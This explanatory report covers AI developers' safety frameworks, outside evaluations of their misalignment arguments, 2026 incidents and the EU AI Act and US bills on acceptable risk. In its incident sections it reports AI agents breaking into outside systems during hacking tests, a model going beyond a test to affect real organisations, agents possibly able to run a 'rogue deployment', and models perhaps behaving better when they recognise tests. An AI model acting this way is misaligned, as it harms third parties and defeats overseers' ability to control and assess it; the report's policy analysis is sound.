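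Anthropic recommends the "strong argument" standard in the table to the whole industry, but does not commit to meeting it if other companies do not. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security measures. It expects these to meet the standard but does not guarantee that they will.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The original 2023 policy had also committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

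### The missing limit

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, consider it a basic failure of risk management to set no limit on residual risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept, or even included a plan for estimating it.

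Collman and colleagues argue that a developer should estimate the total risk that its work imposes on society, and stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. That total should include the chance that the developer overlooks a dangerous ability or has no adequate safeguard for it. Companies instead list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one. To show the difference, Collman and colleagues insert words they consider missing into the companies' own sentences. Where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that pose severe risks, they add "we assess to" before "pose", because a test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do. The oil industry, by comparison, investigates accidents and near misses partly to find dangers that nobody had documented.

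Companies have since replaced most of the documents in that review, and Anthropic has met part of the demand. In its Risk Reports, it must rate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat and explain why the benefits justify that risk. But Anthropic gives the ratings in words and has not announced which rating would be too high. xAI sets numerical limits, but only on how a model answers test questions, which is one step on the path from a model to a disaster. The central charge therefore still holds for all five frameworks in the table.

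Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess at these risks is useful once others can see and criticise it. A company might object that nobody can estimate the risks well enough for a number to be meaningful, and many of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared that distrust. The company can still set a limit on the risk it will accept before it can measure the risk it is taking. Collman and colleagues also expect disaster if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's understanding, but a reader can reject that forecast and still want a limit.

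### One model, from test to signature

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the outside evaluator METR tested it on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. According to METR (2026), the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on poor measures of success. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

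At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's safety policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors. Neither has to approve the decision unless it depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. The Trust can request an outside review. It had not requested one for the August Risk Report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

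That report explains Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5 and a more powerful internal model that it calls Model 2. On misalignment, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about would cause little expected harm. It must also rule out severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, which it considers "very unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour.

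None of these four kinds of evidence alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall conclusion therefore depends on the four being at least partly independent. If models recognise tests and behave better in them, that could mislead Anthropic about its earlier and current models at the same time.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low". It has since raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The policy requires no action in response to such a change. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it did not slow development broadly. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the models had outgrown its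 best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What METR concluded

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

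A favourable verdict on these grounds will not last long, because each more capable model weakens the argument that limited ability keeps the risk low. METR already could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities in its June tests. As that argument weakens, the case for safety will have to rest on monitoring and training, which METR trusted less.

METR also examined the risk from automated research, and in May found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By November, the reviewers agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but they considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

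The reviewers depend on the company for access. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR had scores on 212 benchmarks and ten working days of access to the model. The agreement was unpaid, and METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could edit the summary. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

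METR saw much more evidence for its November work on automated research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust it on much of the reasoning. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

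In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

### Incidents as a check on the ratings

Nobody can check a rating of "low" against a record of catastrophes, but the incidents of 2026 tested some of the assumptions behind it. Claude broke into outside systems four times after a configuration error in hacking tests. One of these break-ins happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. When the company rated the risk "very low" in February, it therefore did not know that one of its models had already broken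 into an outside system.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies to hacking tests without safeguards, and ordinary use should produce far fewer such cases. But the institute had deliberately turned on the internet connection, so a configuration error cannot explain what the model did.

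This bears on a dispute about what caused the earlier break-ins. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that the configuration error best explained them and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. The error and misaligned goals probably both contributed. The error gave the models an opportunity, and the British test showed that Mythos 5 sometimes took such an opportunity when no error was involved.

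From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The company had not noticed this when it wrote the February report, so the report's verdict on chemical and biological weapons assumed protection that some of the traffic did not have. Anthropic later downgraded that verdict. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the gap may have caused no harm.

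Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four break-ins and raised its misalignment rating. The AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents left a test environment and hacked other systems. The European Commission plans to investigate both companies. Tests meant to measure danger caused the incidents at Anthropic and the institute, so developers need to count testing among the activities that carry residual risk.

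### When a rival takes more risk

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit provisions of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI has the most detailed policy on relaxing safeguards when competitors have weaker ones. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that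 statement in September, but may still adjust its security if other public models with similar abilities have weaker protection.

Anthropic has changed its position several times on how competitors' actions affect its own restrictions. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later it extended this to cases where any competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The current policy instead lists situations in which Anthropic will hold back, and its firm promises of delay cover only models that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make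 that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises don't cover the case where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic considers that case likely enough to prepare for, but says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it went ahead mainly because other companies' models were dangerous anyway, it would have to explain in a Risk Report how the risks compared, and the board and the Trust would both have to approve.

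The companies argue that strict safeguards on one model do little good when a similar model has none. Williams and colleagues think this seems reasonable but doubt that a company can establish whether a similar model really lacks safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold for stronger protection. Judging a rival's model is harder because competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that underestimates those safeguards may lower its own for no good reason.

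Even with the facts established, the argument depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five companies each run a chatbot that causes one serious accident a year, such as dangerous medical advice. If one company weakens its safeguards and its accidents rise to five, the total rises to nine. If the other four follow but stay slightly safer, with four accidents each, the total reaches 21. Accidents rise with the number of people who use unsafe models, so every company that follows adds to the harm. The argument works better for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can simply use the weakest model. But attackers can also combine models with different strengths, in which case a second weak model gives them new capabilities.

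The brief warns more broadly that small accepted increases in risk add up, as they can under any baseline that moves with the market. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has called this "risk creep". OpenAI has promised to remain safer than the developer it is responding to, but it could keep that promise while its own risk rises along with that developer's. Williams and colleagues point out that no airline regulator would let a company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

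Anthropic argues that holding back alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei also argues that a leading company can raise other companies' standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

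This last argument partly undermines the case for relaxing safeguards. If competitors copy good practice, a company that keeps its safeguards also reduces the risk from other companies' models, and one that drops them may lead others to do the same. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, one that slowed down alone reduced risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would have. Amodei concedes that there is a tension in his strategy, because a company that stays ahead to influence others also speeds up the field.

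### Dissent from staff, and a pause

Some people with inside knowledge of these decisions have publicly rejected them. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported the resignation and a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged that current models pose little risk.

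Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because the larger one, 10% over a decade, covers models that do not exist yet. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. But no step in companies' procedures for accepting risk sets a limit for the whole course of development. A company could therefore correctly rate each of its models as low-risk at release and still follow a course that its own head of alignment science believes carries that level of risk.

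David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). The views of people who leave deserve some weight because they saw evidence that the companies do not publish, although resignations do not measure risk and those who leave may be unusually worried.

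Amodei has answered the general criticism at length. In a reply to Calvin, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological filters, a delay to Mythos and support for California's AI safety law. He also defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. In his November essay, he accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks good choices can make them very small. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants a slower pace and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

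On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was voluntary, and the July version of the company's scaling policy remained in force. The pause limits what customers and attackers can do with new models, but it does much less to reduce the danger that METR found inside the companies, where agents can continue to work on models that nobody outside has seen.

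## What European law requires

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, limits that freedom with two sets of duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI products for sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets credit or running a power grid. The other covers the largest general-purpose models. Only the first set includes an explicit test for residual risk, which is in Article 9.

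### Article 9, step by step

The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, current to July 2026, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider must first list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate how large those risks are in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a doctor who stops checking the system's suggestions. After release, it must add any risks found in monitoring data.

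The provider then has to reduce the risks in a fixed order, much like the one in the ISO/IEC guide. It must eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must then both be "judged to be acceptable". A provider can therefore do everything feasible and still fail this requirement. It can also fail when the risk from each hazard is acceptable separately, because small risks add up.

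Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and it would also have to pay for any further safety work. For most standalone high-risk systems, no outside body checks the provider's judgement before sale. National authorities can inspect the system later and require changes if it proves dangerous, even if it meets every requirement, but courts make the final decision.

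The law sets no numerical limit on the risk either. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", for example that a hiring tool wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants. Setting the threshold in advance stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but the company chooses both the metric and the threshold. Reducing one risk can also increase another. To check a hiring tool for racial bias, a company may need data on applicants' race, which adds a risk to their privacy, and there is no common unit for comparing the two risks.

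Article 9 does not mention cost. The measures must be "appropriate and targeted", which suggests some sense of proportion, while "technically feasible" suggests that only engineering limits count. Another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. Read literally, that paragraph would exempt a risk that nobody can reasonably reduce from the acceptability test. This would be a strange result, so a court might well read the paragraph as excluding only risks outside the provider's control.

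### Three drafts

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, borrowed the phrase "as far as possible" from medical-device law but left out that law's definition, under which a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, limited the requirement to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate, and Parliament's amendments of June 2023 went further.

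| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | not mentioned | included | not mentioned |
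| Advice from experts and affected groups | not mentioned | "when relevant" | not mentioned |

The final text kept Parliament's phrase about feasibility but dropped the word "reasonably" from the judgement of what remains.

A hypothetical example shows how much money depends on how the law is read. A company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software's mistakes cause €2.5 million of harm a year. Engineers propose four technically feasible measures.

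| Measure | Yearly cost to the company | Value of hospital staff time lost | Yearly harm prevented | Which readings require it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more varied patient data | €0.5 million | none | €1 million | all |
| Add a second model that checks the first | €3 million | none | €0.6 million | all except plain cost-benefit |
| Build a separate version for each hospital | €20 million | none | €0.4 million | "as far as possible", with or without the medical-device definition |
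| Pass every uncertain case to staff | almost nothing | €4 million | €0.2 million | only "as far as possible" without that definition |

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the company spends €0.5 million and leaves €1.5 million of harm. Under ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10 and the hospitals' losses counted, it spends €3.5 million and leaves €0.9 million of harm. With the medical-device definition, it spends €23.5 million, because it may reject a measure only if the measure would reduce benefit more than risk. Without that definition, it must also pass uncertain cases to staff, which prevents €0.2 million of harm but wastes €4 million of their time.

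### The argument against "as far as possible"

The fullest criticism of the Commission's draft was *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, by the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023). They shared the device makers' objection that the rule has no stopping point, and described the device industry's response. The association of bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

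Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to stop reducing risk at the "state of the art", as device makers had, and they found the official definition of that term close to circular. The rule sounds stricter than any other, but the industry ends up deciding what it requires under either of two readings. If "state of the art" means good industry practice, large technology companies largely decide what that is. In 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted, for fear of losing ground to OpenAI. If the term means technical standards, the decision is made by committees of mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

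They preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. This test considers the three factors in the Hand test and also how much a precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but no country imposes one, because cars would lose most of their usefulness. The test can also count against a company whose system brings little benefit.

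Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves set out a serious case for strictness. A company that is allowed to weigh cost has an interest in resolving every doubt in its own favour. Even judges find it hard to weigh one person's rights against another's convenience, and engineers would have to do it before anyone has used the system. Under a strict rule, companies at least know that regulators won't tolerate carelessness. Strictness also fits the precautionary principle in EU law, which favours caution when the danger of a new technology is uncertain.

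They proposed giving cost less weight than risk and resolving doubts in favour of caution. They suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because it favours safety over cost more strongly as the danger grows, and AI has some very unlikely but very grave risks.

The consultants' advice is the best evidence on their side, because inspectors can check less when a rule leads companies to keep the real calculation in a second file. But disclosing the calculation does not make it accurate, and there is no agreed price for harms such as a wrongly refused loan or a biased exam mark.

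### What the final words mean

Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be workable only if the surrounding text softened it. Lawmakers then kept the phrase but removed two of the softening passages, which provided for reasonable judgement and for weighing risks against benefits. Part of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection to the first draft therefore applies to the current law.

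Legal scholars disagree about what the remaining text requires. Schneeberger and colleagues read the removal of "as far as possible" as allowing cost-benefit analysis. The argument for this reading starts from the Act's stated aims, which include supporting innovation as well as protection. A stricter standard would force companies to spend more on some safeguards than the harm they prevent would cost, and would keep some useful systems off the market. On this view, lost usefulness also counts against a safeguard, so a very useful system may keep somewhat more risk than a trivial one. Ebers objects to allowing more risk for more useful systems, because the Act classifies systems by their danger and takes almost no account of their benefits.

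Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads ALARP into the Act. On this reading, banned uses such as social scoring correspond to the intolerable risks of the British system, and the many AI products without special duties correspond to the broadly acceptable ones. High-risk systems fall between the two, where ALARP applies. Teichmann adds that, as in the ISO/IEC guide, the acceptable level of risk falls as safeguards improve.

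The comparison fits the structure of the Act well but its wording less well, since Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion and the Commission had rejected ALARP for medical devices in 2010. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which remains in a rule on systems that keep learning after release, as another way of expressing ALARP, the reading that the Commission had rejected. The economic reading has a similar weakness, because Parliament proposed an explicit reference to reasonableness and lawmakers left it out. ALARP is still the better guess about what courts will decide, because it treats feasible measures as the normal duty without requiring companies to take absurd ones.

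A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. But those standards are general and are unlikely to specify how much risk is acceptable in a particular hiring tool or triage system.

Courts will also tend to review these decisions after an accident, when a rare event looks more predictable than it was. Company law addresses this problem through the business judgment rule, under which judges ask whether directors decided in good faith and with enough information, not whether the decision turned out well. Applied to Article 9, the rule would reward companies for keeping honest records. But it was designed for decisions whose losses fall on a company's own shareholders. The people harmed by a high-risk system did not choose its maker, so they have a stronger claim to have a court judge for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

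### The timetable and the bill

None of this binds providers yet. The duties for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. RadarFirst's *The EU's Latest AI Act Changes Signal a New Era* describes a political agreement of 7 May 2026 that sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for certain standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause, saying the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. Companies also complained that the technical standards they were supposed to follow did not exist yet, which was a fair objection to the deadline but not to the duties themselves.

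The best-known cost estimates date from 2021. The Commission's proposal assumed an average high-risk system worth €170,000 and put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's price. Organisations using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

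The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the draft, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy far more, €31 billion over five years, and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that this estimate misused their results. The study's highest estimate, about 17% of the cost of a system, applied only to high-risk systems whose makers were not already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, a 17% increase in their cost raises the average cost of AI by 1.7%.

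CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but the low estimates cover only work such as checking data, writing documentation, arranging human oversight and testing accuracy. They leave out what a company must spend to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. For the triage software, that sum ranged from €0.5 million to €23.5 million, depending on how a few words were interpreted. The estimates also predate the duties on general-purpose models.

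### The largest models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act does not specify how far a provider must reduce them and, for these models, does not even require anyone to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

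A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills this gap for the companies that sign it. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

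Under the Code, companies still set their own limits but must explain them, which critics said the companies' own frameworks failed to do. xAI, for instance, would have to justify its limits on test results as well as state them. The Code's promise not to continue is also firmer than some companies' own policies. Anthropic's scaling policy guarantees a delay only in certain situations. Under the Code, a company may not go ahead with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, whatever its rivals do, although it can still argue that the risks are acceptable.

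According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which must show that it complies by other means.

### If the Commission disagrees

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

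The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every kind of access that the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of an infringement. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

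METR's access to Anthropic's models, by contrast, depends on the company's consent. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission could not yet compel access at that time.

A company with €50 billion in yearly sales could lose €1.5 billion to a 3% fine. If it thought the Commission would catch one violation in ten, the expected fine would be €150 million, which would outweigh any smaller saving on safety.

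The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so to punish a company for accepting too much, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess or mitigate the danger. A company with a lenient criterion and a long justification for it might escape a penalty. Procedural faults are easier to prove. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Early cases will probably concern such conduct, or missing assessments, more than the level of risk.

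### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the first round of requests covers security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

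The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, on 9 October. The Commission lists the subjects as incidents of lost control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves. An alert from the panel can lead the Commission to evaluate a model or demand changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

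By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

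The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's text offers some support to both sides. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to attack real organisations. The case for the exemption is weakest where a company was testing a model it already sold. Andrš (2026)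 argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

If the exemption holds, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before these duties applied, even though METR placed much of the current danger inside the companies. A pause in releases like Anthropic's would then keep new models away from both attackers and European regulators. If the exemption does not hold, companies will have to assess the risk of dangerous experiments before running them, which will slow some research.

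## What American legislators propose and how industry answers

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from sale, but the United States Congress has passed no comparable law. Since 2024, American legislators have argued over whether to forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous or only to make companies disclose the danger. Much of that argument has been over the phrase "unreasonable risk".

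### What makes a risk unreasonable

American law already uses the phrase in conflicting ways. In negligence cases, it usually means applying the Hand test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 started from a similar balance, letting the Environmental Protection Agency restrict substances that posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not shown that its rule was the least burdensome one that would suffice. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase "unreasonable risk" but told the agency to ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. An AI bill that does not define the phrase therefore leaves a court to decide whether the cost of a safeguard matters.

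California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or "reasonable care". To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The list did not include cost or benefit, though lawyers would surely have argued about both.

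### From a ban to a duty to disclose

Wiener argued that the largest developers had already promised governments to test for such dangers, and that the bill would hold them to that promise. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic, which had obtained several changes to the bill, wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules were a matter for Congress and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

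Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He preferred rules that took account of where and how people use a system.

The objection about size is fair, because the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year, but that is a reason to cover more models rather than none. Rules about use also do little to stop an attacker who plans an epidemic with a general-purpose chatbot, because the attacker uses the model directly rather than through an institution such as a hospital or bank.

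New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendment removed the bar. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark with California, which had passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025.

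| Law | Bars release at "unreasonable risk"? | Size of harm it addresses | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | yes | mass casualties or $500 million | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| RAISE as passed (2025) | yes | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 (2025) | no | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | $1 million per violation |
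| RAISE as amended (2026) | no | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | $1 million, then $3 million |

Without the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, a company whose own tests reveal a serious danger can describe the danger accurately and release the model anyway. Opponents of the ban argue that a company cannot know in advance what a court will call unreasonable, especially when nobody can estimate the risk well. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were evenly divided on a strict ban for the same reason.

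Bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability, and all three would require major developers to publish their safety plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law makes the company's commitments enforceable, but the company still chooses them, so a developer that sets itself lenient limits, or none, can comply more easily. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to the framework requirement.

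Illinois has since joined the other two states with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### A federal test that counts benefits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a long draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

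The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines when catastrophic risk is acceptable, which the state laws do not. A developer has reduced the risk enough when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains, given the likelihood and size of each. This rule applies in full to companies with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They must hire a private verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce to check whether they meet it.

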